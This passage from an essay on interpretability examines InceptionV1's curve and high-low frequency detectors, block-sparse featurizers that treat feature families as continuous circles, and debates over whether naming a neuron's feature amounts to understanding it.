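max(0, cos φ · cos θ + sin φ · sin θ) = max(0, cos(θ − φ))

The neuron takes a weighted sum of the two coordinates and applies ReLU. Its output is highest when θ equals φ and falls to zero 90 degrees away. Five neurons with different weights would respond as follows.

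| Angle of the curve | Neuron at 0° | Neuron at 45° | Neuron at 90° | Neuron at 180° | Neuron at 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 120° | 0 | 0.26 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 210° | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.87 | 0.50 |

The four neurons at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees completely determine the angle, even though each column looks like a separate detector with its own tuning curve. Subtracting the output at 180 degrees from the output at 0 degrees gives cos θ, and subtracting the output at 270 from the output at 90 gives sin θ. The neuron at 45 degrees therefore adds no information, and a hundred more at other angles would enlarge the family without adding information or a new feature.

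### One block for every curve

A block-sparse featurizer is designed to find such a circle whole. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, introduced three versions, all of which replace the single directions of a sparse autoencoder with blocks of several directions. Nick Cammarata, who had worked on the original curve detectors, was one of the authors. The approximation becomes

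x ≈ Σ_(g active) z_g D_g

where D_g is a set of b directions and z_g is a list of b numbers that says how much of each to use. In two of the versions, the model calculates the length ‖z_g‖ for every block, keeps a fixed number of blocks with the greatest lengths and sets the rest to zero. The third shrinks all the blocks and drops the weakest. Sparsity applies to whole blocks, so the numbers inside an active block can vary freely, and they can be negative.

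A block with two directions can represent a curve of strength s at angle θ as z = (s cos θ, s sin θ). The length of z is s at every angle, so it measures how strongly the curve is present, while the direction of z gives the curve's orientation.

The sparsity penalty encourages an ordinary sparse autoencoder to break up the same circle. Reproducing a point exactly usually takes two active features, and the penalty applies to both. If each short arc has its own feature, the penalty applies to only one, though the reconstruction has a small error. Fel and colleagues argue that these arc features are therefore a product of the penalty.

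The researchers first tested the method on artificial mixtures of circles, spheres and other shapes. The blocks recovered 93% to 97% of the variance in each shape's contribution, compared with about 53% for a sparse autoencoder. The researchers generated the data according to the method's assumptions, so the test shows that the method works when those assumptions hold, but not whether they hold in a real network.

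For InceptionV1, researchers trained a featurizer with blocks of 16 directions, far more than a circle needs, and showed the network artificial curves at every orientation. One block stayed active throughout. As the curve turned through 360 degrees, the block's contribution traced a closed loop, which the researchers broke down into Fourier modes. The first mode completes one cycle per full turn of the curve, the second two and the third three, whereas a perfect circle would have only the first mode.

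| | Mode 1 | Mode 2 | Mode 3 | Mode 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curve block | 58.9% | 18.3% | 12.0% | 7.2% |
| Layer's response before the featurizer | 43.6% | 25.9% | 16.8% | 7.4% |
| Test input with one mode plus random noise | 65.6% | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.04% |

The percentages are shares of the variance as the angle changes. The last row is a check that the method does not create the higher modes. The researchers fed the block an artificial input made of the first mode plus random noise, with the noise matched in size to the real input's activity outside that mode. The second and third modes almost vanished, so the ones found with the real input must come from the network.

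Fel, Kowal and Byun, in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, describe the higher modes as symmetries the model has learned. A plainer explanation is that each neuron responds to a narrow range of angles. Suppose every neuron in a family computes max(0, cos(θ − φ) − 0.5), where φ is its preferred angle, so it fires only within 60 degrees of φ. The first three modes would then hold 61%, 30% and 8% of the family's variance, however many neurons there were. These are not the measured shares, but the calculation shows that ordinary tuning curves can produce sizeable higher modes. The check with noise does not rule out this explanation.

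Fel and colleagues also use the second mode to explain curve-detecting neurons whose responses repeat every 180 degrees, but they report no test of this on individual neurons. Gorton's results suggest another explanation for at least some of these neurons. They suggest that neuron 359 combines two separate features, a left curve and a right curve. If those curves point in opposite directions, the neuron's response would repeat every 180 degrees. Under Fel and colleagues' explanation, the neuron would instead follow one mode of a continuous feature. Both explanations could predict the same response to a single artificial curve.

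### One feature or many

The catalogue has ten curve detectors in mixed3b, Gorton's autoencoder has more, and the block-sparse featurizer has one block. All three cover the same 360 degrees of orientation, so the counts don't conflict. The size of a family mostly reflects how finely someone, or the network itself, has divided a continuous range.

This affects other numbers based on the catalogue. Curve-related neurons make up 6% of mixed3b, which is a fair measure of how much of the layer is devoted to curves but not of how many things the layer detects. All thirty of these neurons sit in one branch, and the tiny probability of that happening by chance assumes that each was placed independently. But the ten curve detectors among them may have formed together as one feature. Their clustering is still evidence that the family is real, but it should not count as ten separate pieces of evidence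 that curves belong in the 5×5 branch.

The label "curve" still fits. Neurons, autoencoder features and the block all respond to artificial curves in an orderly way as the angle changes, and the newer methods gave no evidence that the neurons had been detecting something else. If anything, the label fits better than before, because the block separates the presence of a curve from its orientation.

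The individual neuron is not the natural unit of meaning. A label such as "curve at 36 degrees" describes one orientation within a family of curve features, and that particular orientation may have no significance. Neurons like 44 in conv2d1 cannot be described by a single label.

Neurons are still units of computation. The featurizer learned its block from the layer's activity, so saying that curve detectors "read from" a circle is a way of describing that activity. The circle is not a separate component that feeds the neurons. A sparsity penalty cannot explain why the neurons themselves are tuned to slices, because InceptionV1 was trained without one.

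The slices may be useful to the network because ReLU acts on each neuron separately. For example, the boundary detectors in mixed3b add the outputs of opposite high-low frequency detectors, whereas opposite points would cancel in a weighted sum of a circle's coordinates. Fel and colleagues changed images by moving activity within a block in an image generator, but they report no such intervention on InceptionV1, so it is unknown whether its later layers use the curve loop as a whole.

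The wider evidence for blocks also comes from another network, the self-supervised model DINOv3. In its final layer, block-sparse descriptions needed fewer bits than a sparse autoencoder's, and an average block used between two and four dimensions. The early layers of InceptionV1, a classifier from 2014, could be different.

### The families nobody has redone

None of these studies re-analyses the high-low frequency detectors or the colour families as continuous features. The nearest result for colour comes from research cited by Goodfire, the interpretability company where Fel and colleagues did much of their work. It shows that image models represent colours on smooth surfaces organised by hue, saturation and lightness. If the same is true of InceptionV1's early layers, the colour-contrast detectors could be samples from such a surface, and the particular pairs in the catalogue, such as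 blue and yellow, would matter less than they seem to.

The case for a circle is stronger for the high-low frequency detectors. All fifteen take input from the same two groups of neurons, and the weights in *High-Low Frequency Detectors* resemble a Sobel filter turned to different angles. Sobel filters have a convenient property, which is that adding the left-right version to the top-bottom version gives a diagonal one:

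| Left-right | Top-bottom | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| −1, 0, 1 | −1, −2, −1 | −2, −2, 0 |
| −2, 0, 2 | 0, 0, 0 | −2, 0, 2 |
| −1, 0, 1 | 1, 2, 1 | 0, 2, 2 |

Other proportions give approximately the angles in between. If the detectors' weights behaved the same way, each detector would compute a weighted sum of only two numbers, the left-right and top-bottom differences in texture, and then apply ReLU. As in the worked example with the circle, each of the fifteen neurons would then represent part of a single feature.

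The real weights are less regular than a Sobel filter, so two numbers may not be enough. Anyone with the network's weights could check by measuring how well two basic grids reproduce the variation among the fifteen. Another place to look would be the autoencoder that Gorton trained on the 3×3 branch of mixed3a, since that branch contains neurons 70, 110 and 136, which are all high-low frequency detectors.

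## Whether naming a feature after finding it counts as understanding

The OpenAI group chose the name "high-low frequency detector" after seeing which images made the neurons fire. The name might reflect a discovery about the neurons, or it might only describe those images. Researchers disagree about how to tell which, partly because they want different things from an explanation.

### Description before theory

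Olah and colleagues study neural networks empirically, as biologists study organisms. In 2020 they compared their field to what Thomas Kuhn, a historian of science, described as science without a paradigm, in which researchers do not yet agree on what to study, which methods to use or how to judge the results. Some machine learning researchers wanted a benchmark for interpretation methods, while researchers in human-computer interaction wanted user studies. Olah and colleagues proposed judging the work by whether its claims about a particular network are true and falsifiable.

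Naming a feature is a reasonable start toward understanding it. Robert Hooke's *Micrographia* contained the first picture of a cell, a purely qualitative result that came long before any theory of what cells do.

Naming a feature can also lead to predictions that could prove false. Olah and colleagues argue that for a small enough circuit, the effect of changing a weight becomes a question of mathematics. The invented detector from the earlier worked example, for instance, outputs 1.4 when sharp feathers are on the left and blur is on the right, and 0 when the left varies strongly at both frequencies and the right is blank. Setting its low-frequency weights to zero should lower the first output to 0.8 and raise the second to 0.9. If a real detector's outputs changed in the opposite directions, that would refute the account of its circuit.

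Olah and Adam Jermyn later defended qualitative work at more length in *Reflections on Qualitative Research*. They warn that a precise measurement is of little use if nobody knows whether it tracks the right property. They cite Anscombe's quartet, four sets of points that have the same mean, standard deviation and correlation but look very different on a graph. Their team had once been encouraged by the summary statistics for a new way of extracting features, and discovered a problem with the method only by looking at the features.

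They suggest looking for a "signal of structure", a pattern that is too complex to be noise and could not have come from the method of observation. One of their examples is the weights between InceptionV1's curve detectors. They argue that a pattern this striking is significant even if researchers selected it from hundreds of uninteresting ones.

That is a good reason to believe the weights contain something worth explaining, but several names could fit the same pattern. Olah and Jermyn accept that people could argue over the interpretation and that it is very easy to fool oneself with qualitative research.

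### Labels that take no risk

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argue that a vivid picture can give researchers a strong feeling that they understand a network, even if the picture misrepresents it. They compare inspecting such pictures to taking a Rorschach test, since researchers may see whatever they already believed.

Their first case study is saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly led to a network's decision. In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues replaced networks' trained weights with random ones and found that many of the methods still produced nearly the same maps. The maps also resembled the output of a simple edge detector, which uses no information about the network. People find edges important, so the maps had looked right for reasons unrelated to the decision.

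The second case study concerns labels for single neurons. Leavitt and Morcos describe experiments on class selectivity, which measures how much a neuron's response differs between categories of image. In one experiment, removing highly selective neurons did no more harm than removing neurons that were hard to interpret. In another, they penalized selectivity during training and found that reducing it could improve performance. A neuron can therefore have a clear label without being important to the network.

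These results have limited relevance to early vision. A high-low frequency detector fires for a hummingbird, a microphone and a watermark, so it probably has low class selectivity even though it is selective for a visual pattern. The experiments do not establish how much the network depends on such patterns.

Leavitt and Morcos also show how to make a vague claim falsifiable. The table lists their four steps, which are about neurons selective for a feature, alongside an equivalent claim about the high-low frequency detectors.

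| Strength | Claim by Leavitt and Morcos | Equivalent for high-low frequency detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Very weak | Selective neurons are the foundation of the network's function | Frequency boundaries are fundamental to InceptionV1 |
| Weak | If selectivity is important, selective neurons should exist | If frequency boundaries are important, some neurons should detect them |
| Average | Removing selective neurons should lower accuracy | Removing the fifteen detectors should lower accuracy |
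| Strong | Removing neurons selective for curves should lower accuracy on round objects, in proportion to their selectivity; if the network relies more on combinations of neurons, removing those should do more harm | Removing the detectors should lower accuracy most on photographs where fine texture meets blur; if the feature is spread across neurons, removing the whole combination should do more harm |

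Finding fifteen detectors supports only the weak claim. But all four claims are about importance, and a neuron can detect exactly what its label describes even if other neurons make it redundant. Different tests, one using artificial patterns and one using weights, could each have contradicted the claim that these neurons detect a change of frequency.

Leavitt and Morcos listed *Zoom In* among work that relied only on visualization or other qualitative evidence. This was unfair to the work on curve detectors, for which Olah and colleagues had already described tests with artificial curves and hand-written weights. It was a fairer description of how the group labelled the many neurons in the catalogue that they had looked at for only a few minutes. A sceptic can reasonably argue that the two best-tested families tell us little about whether those labels are correct.

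### Using the knowledge to change a network

An engineer might judge a correct label by what it makes possible. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that interpretation should help people find and correct the internal causes of bad behaviour. To be good enough for debugging, a claim needs a stable causal unit, predictable effects when someone intervenes on it, and clear criteria for success or failure. The paper finds that causal and mechanistic research meets Leavitt and Morcos's standard better than other approaches, but that its hypotheses are still only weakly to moderately falsifiable.

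Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, describe how researchers fooled CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, by sticking a written label on an object. CLIP classified an apple labelled "phone" as a phone. Highlighting the label as the important part of the image would not explain why the word affected the classification more than the fruit did. Researchers then found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to text about it. This knowledge was useful because it made the mistake easy to explain and similar mistakes easy to predict.

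Leavitt and Morcos give another example from a study of networks that generate images. Bau and colleagues identified groups of neurons in these networks and changed their activity to control whether windows or people appeared. This is stronger evidence than a correlation between the neurons' activity and windows, because the researchers caused the change in the images.

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* reports no repair or improvement to InceptionV1, but its account of the boundary detectors suggests a prediction. If someone replaced the blurred background behind a hummingbird with one as finely textured as the feathers, the boundary detectors should lose one of their cues. Swapping the sharpness of the bird and the background should matter much less, because the detectors mostly ignore which side is finer. An engineer would also want to know whether replacing the background made the network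 misclassify more birds.

A natural scientist could reply that a true statement may become useful only long after its discovery, or never. Early neurons are also an awkward place to fix a model's errors. The output of a mixed3a neuron is available to all 480 neurons in the next layer, so changing it to correct one mistake could easily cause others. The lack of a practical use is therefore weak evidence against the label, but it does mean that the label hasn't been put to a demanding test.

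### What philosophers add

Philosophers of science have long distinguished explanation from description. A mechanistic explanation identifies the parts of a system, what each part does and how their organisation produces the behaviour. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) emphasises that such an explanation reveals ways to control the system that a description or a general law does not. Researchers can learn what each part contributes by altering one at a time.

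Kästner and Crook, philosophers at the University of Bayreuth, use the work on InceptionV1 as their main example of this kind of explanation. They regard the hand-written curve detectors as a severe test in the philosopher Deborah Mayo's sense. A hypothesis passes a severe test if it fits the data and would probably have failed the test if it were false.

By that definition, the match in behaviour is a severe test only when combined with the evidence from the weights, because a different circuit could produce the same responses.

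Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, similarly distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match. They require an explanation to concern the network itself, refer to real parts of it, trace a continuous chain of causes and be falsifiable.

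These requirements do not always single out one explanation. A companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025), cites a case where two research groups proposed mechanisms for the same model that both appeared valid but contradicted each other. It therefore compares explanations by further qualities, including simplicity and success with new data.

### Four tests for a name

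These positions suggest four tests for a feature's name:

- **It describes known cases.** The name should fit the images that led researchers to choose it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this mundane success and compare it to a model's score on its training data. It is the easiest test, because people can keep adjusting a name until it fits.
- **It predicts new cases.** The name should also say how the neuron will respond to images that played no part in choosing it, including images that should leave it inactive.
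- **It matches the mechanism.** The neuron's inputs should produce the response in the way the name implies.
- **It explains why the feature is there.** Training should have a reason to produce the feature, such as its usefulness to later layers.

The last test goes beyond what Ayonrinde and Jaburi require of a mechanistic explanation. They treat explanations by purpose, such as "the heart exists to pump blood", as a separate kind. A complete account of a detector's weights could meet all their requirements without explaining why training produced the detector.

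The table applies the tests to three families and to a typical mixed3b neuron that the catalogue could not categorise.

| Neurons | Describes known cases | Predicts new cases | Matches the mechanism | Explains why it is there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-low frequency detectors | yes | yes for artificial patterns; uncertain for ordinary photographs | largely, from the weights | partly: boundary detectors use them |
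| Black-and-white detectors | yes | no systematic test reported | largely, from the weights | tentatively: greyscale photographs may be more common in some categories |
| Curve detectors | yes | yes for artificial curves and rotated photographs | yes for plain curves, from weights and a reconstruction | partly: circle and spiral detectors use them |
| Uncategorised mixed3b neuron | no adequate name | no name to test | weights known, their meaning unclear | no |

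The black-and-white detectors meet the test of mechanism better than the test of prediction, so researchers don't have to pass the tests in order. The detectors' weights also suggest the missing experiment, which is to add colour gradually to a grey patch and check that the response falls steadily, whichever colour is used.

Researchers know every weight of the uncategorised neuron and can calculate its exact response to any image. Ayonrinde and Jaburi would describe this as complete knowledge of the implementation, the lowest of three levels that the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished. The higher levels are the algorithm the system uses and the goal of the computation. As this neuron shows, researchers can know the implementation completely and still know little about the algorithm or the goal.

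A neuron without a name may still have an explanation. It could combine several features, as neuron 44 in conv2d1 does, and a list of those features would then pass tests that no single label passes. The neuron might also have no short description.

None of the families fully passes the fourth test. Boundary detectors use high-low frequency detectors, which is a plausible reason for the family to exist, but later layers can come to use a feature that first arose for some other reason. Researchers could train copies of the network on photographs in which everything is equally sharp. If the family still formed, blurred backgrounds could not be the main reason for it. They could also save copies throughout training to see whether high-low frequency detectors appear before boundary detectors or together with them.

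### Features that seem obvious afterwards

Olah and colleagues were at first confused by the high-low frequency detectors but later found them "simple and elegant". They report the same experience with many other neurons, which matched no feature they had guessed in advance but turned out to be doing something natural.

Finding the family before naming it could count in favour of the label. A common worry about naming features is that people find only what they expect, and the OpenAI group did not expect this family. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* addresses the related worry that people can understand only the most intuitive parts of a network. It gives the family as an example of a less intuitive feature that people managed to explain.

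A sceptic could reply that almost anything can look natural once explained. The feeling of elegance is evidence for a label only if correct labels produce it more often than wrong ones. Saliency maps also felt right, and Leavitt and Morcos advise researchers to be more sceptical the more intuitive a result seems. Surprise offers limited protection too, because only the first observation is surprising. Once the group had the idea of a frequency detector, they could look for confirmation like anyone else.

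Ayonrinde and Jaburi provide a way to make this dispute more precise. They draw on the physicist David Deutsch, who argues that a good explanation is hard to vary, meaning that nobody can easily adjust it to fit whatever turns up. They give an explanation E the score

hv(E) = log(Acc(E)) − k(E)

where Acc(E) is the probability that the explanation gives to the observed data and k(E) is its complexity. An explanation is hard to vary if every small change to it lowers the score.

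Suppose a neuron fires for ten photographs. Eight show a sharp object against a blurred background, one shows a watermark, and one shows brushed metal beside a shiny screen. The label "sharp object on a blurred background" assigns a probability of 0.9 to each of the first eight responses and 0.1 to each of the other two. The label "change of frequency" assigns 0.9 to all ten. Each label takes 20 bits to state, and each exception adds another 10 bits. The scores below use base-2 logarithms.

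| Label | log₂ of probability | Complexity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp object on a blurred background | −7.9 | 20 | −27.9 |
| The same, with two exceptions added | −1.5 | 40 | −41.5 |
| Change of frequency | −1.5 | 20 | −21.5 |

The exceptions make the first label fit all ten photographs, but they add more complexity than the better fit justifies. The frequency label fits equally well without exceptions. A label that researchers patched together afterwards would tend to look like the second row.

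However, the complexity of a label depends on what people already know. "Change of frequency" is a short description for someone who knows what spatial frequency is, but anyone else would need a much longer one. In the companion paper's terms, description length is relative to a background theory. A feature can therefore come to seem simple because researchers have acquired a concept, without any new evidence about the neurons. Kästner and Crook cite the high-low frequency detectors as a case in which scientists invented a new concept. But specialists in texture vision already had most of that concept, so the feature might have seemed simple to them from the start.

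An explanation's elegance in hindsight is poor evidence either way. The tests with artificial patterns and weights are more informative. The published article presents the test results as confirmed predictions, but readers cannot tell from it whether the researchers made those predictions before seeing the data. The two groups of inputs that the researchers later found in other networks are harder to dismiss, because the researchers had already developed their account on InceptionV1.

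### Whether small statements add up

Even if every claim about the high-low frequency detectors is true, the fifteen neurons are a tiny part of InceptionV1. Olah and colleagues accept that statements about circuits are much narrower than those about the behaviour of a whole network. They hope that people can eventually break any statement about the network's behaviour into statements about its circuits, so that circuits would provide a foundation for the rest. *Curve detectors* expresses a similar hope that researchers might be able to reverse-engineer whole networks if every neuron and circuit were meaningful, but immediately adds that some neurons are not.

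Early vision has 188,416 pairs of neurons in adjacent layers (64 × 64, 64 × 192, 192 × 256 and 256 × 480), which gives a rough idea of how much there is to explain. A complete account of the connections into and out of the fifteen detectors would cover 10,080 pairs, or about 5%. Researchers have explained only the strongest of these connections, and seven more Inception modules follow early vision.

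Kästner and Crook respond that nobody has to examine every parameter separately. Patterns recur, so one description can cover a whole family, and the same kind of circuit can appear in several places. They add that an explanation may be useful without covering every weight, that researchers may be able to automate some of the work, and that findings from one model may transfer to others. The same families appear in several networks, which supports the last point, at least for early vision.

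Their summary of the existing work is too generous, though. They write that the researchers' explanation makes the first five layers of InceptionV1 intelligible, but the researchers had low confidence in many of the families and could not describe some of the neurons in mixed3b.

More labels would not prevent small errors from accumulating when one description depends on another. Suppose the description of each layer captures 95% of what matters and the losses multiply. Then 77% would remain after the five layers of early vision (0.95⁵), and 54% after all twelve of the network's main stages (three convolution layers and nine Inception modules). In practice, the losses might partly cancel or the network might amplify them, so accurate descriptions of each layer do not guarantee an accurate description of the whole network.

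Experiments described by Leavitt and Morcos show a similar difficulty in judging a neuron's importance. When researchers removed neurons one at a time, the selective ones appeared to matter no more than the others, but when another team removed many together, selectivity appeared to be mildly beneficial. Neurons can substitute for one another, so the effects of removing each one alone may not predict the effect of removing several.

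In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate circuit research highly for accuracy and for tracing causes, but poorly for unification, because most studies explain one circuit and don't predict which others to expect or show how they relate. They ask whether cataloguing every feature in a model is much different from naming all the beetles in an ecosystem while learning nothing about how they evolved or interact. They object only to research that stops at the catalogue.

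The work on InceptionV1 has gone a little further than the beetle comparison implies. The rule connecting a pattern's symmetry to the orientations its family must cover also applies to features that nobody has found yet. For example, a detector for three identical spokes, spaced 120 degrees apart, should need relatives covering only 120 degrees. But the rule doesn't specify which patterns a network will learn, so researchers could not have used it to predict the high-low frequency detectors.

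How complete an account needs to be also depends on its purpose. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob, who says that one can interpret a network only "at a given scale of precision". An account that leaves out a few per cent of early vision could be excellent science but still be inadequate for someone who needs a guarantee about a network's behaviour, because the missing part could cause a rare but serious mistake.

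Researchers could measure what the published descriptions miss by extending the approach used for the hand-written curve detectors. They could write weights for all five layers from the descriptions, connect them to the original later layers without retraining, and see how far the ImageNet error rate rises above 10.07%. A small rise would mean that the descriptions together capture most of what early vision contributes to classification. A large rise would be harder to interpret, but replacing one family at a time could help locate the cause. Natural scientists, sceptics and engineers would all have reason to accept the result, because the experiment would test a broad claim, could easily fail, and would measure how well the network classifies images.
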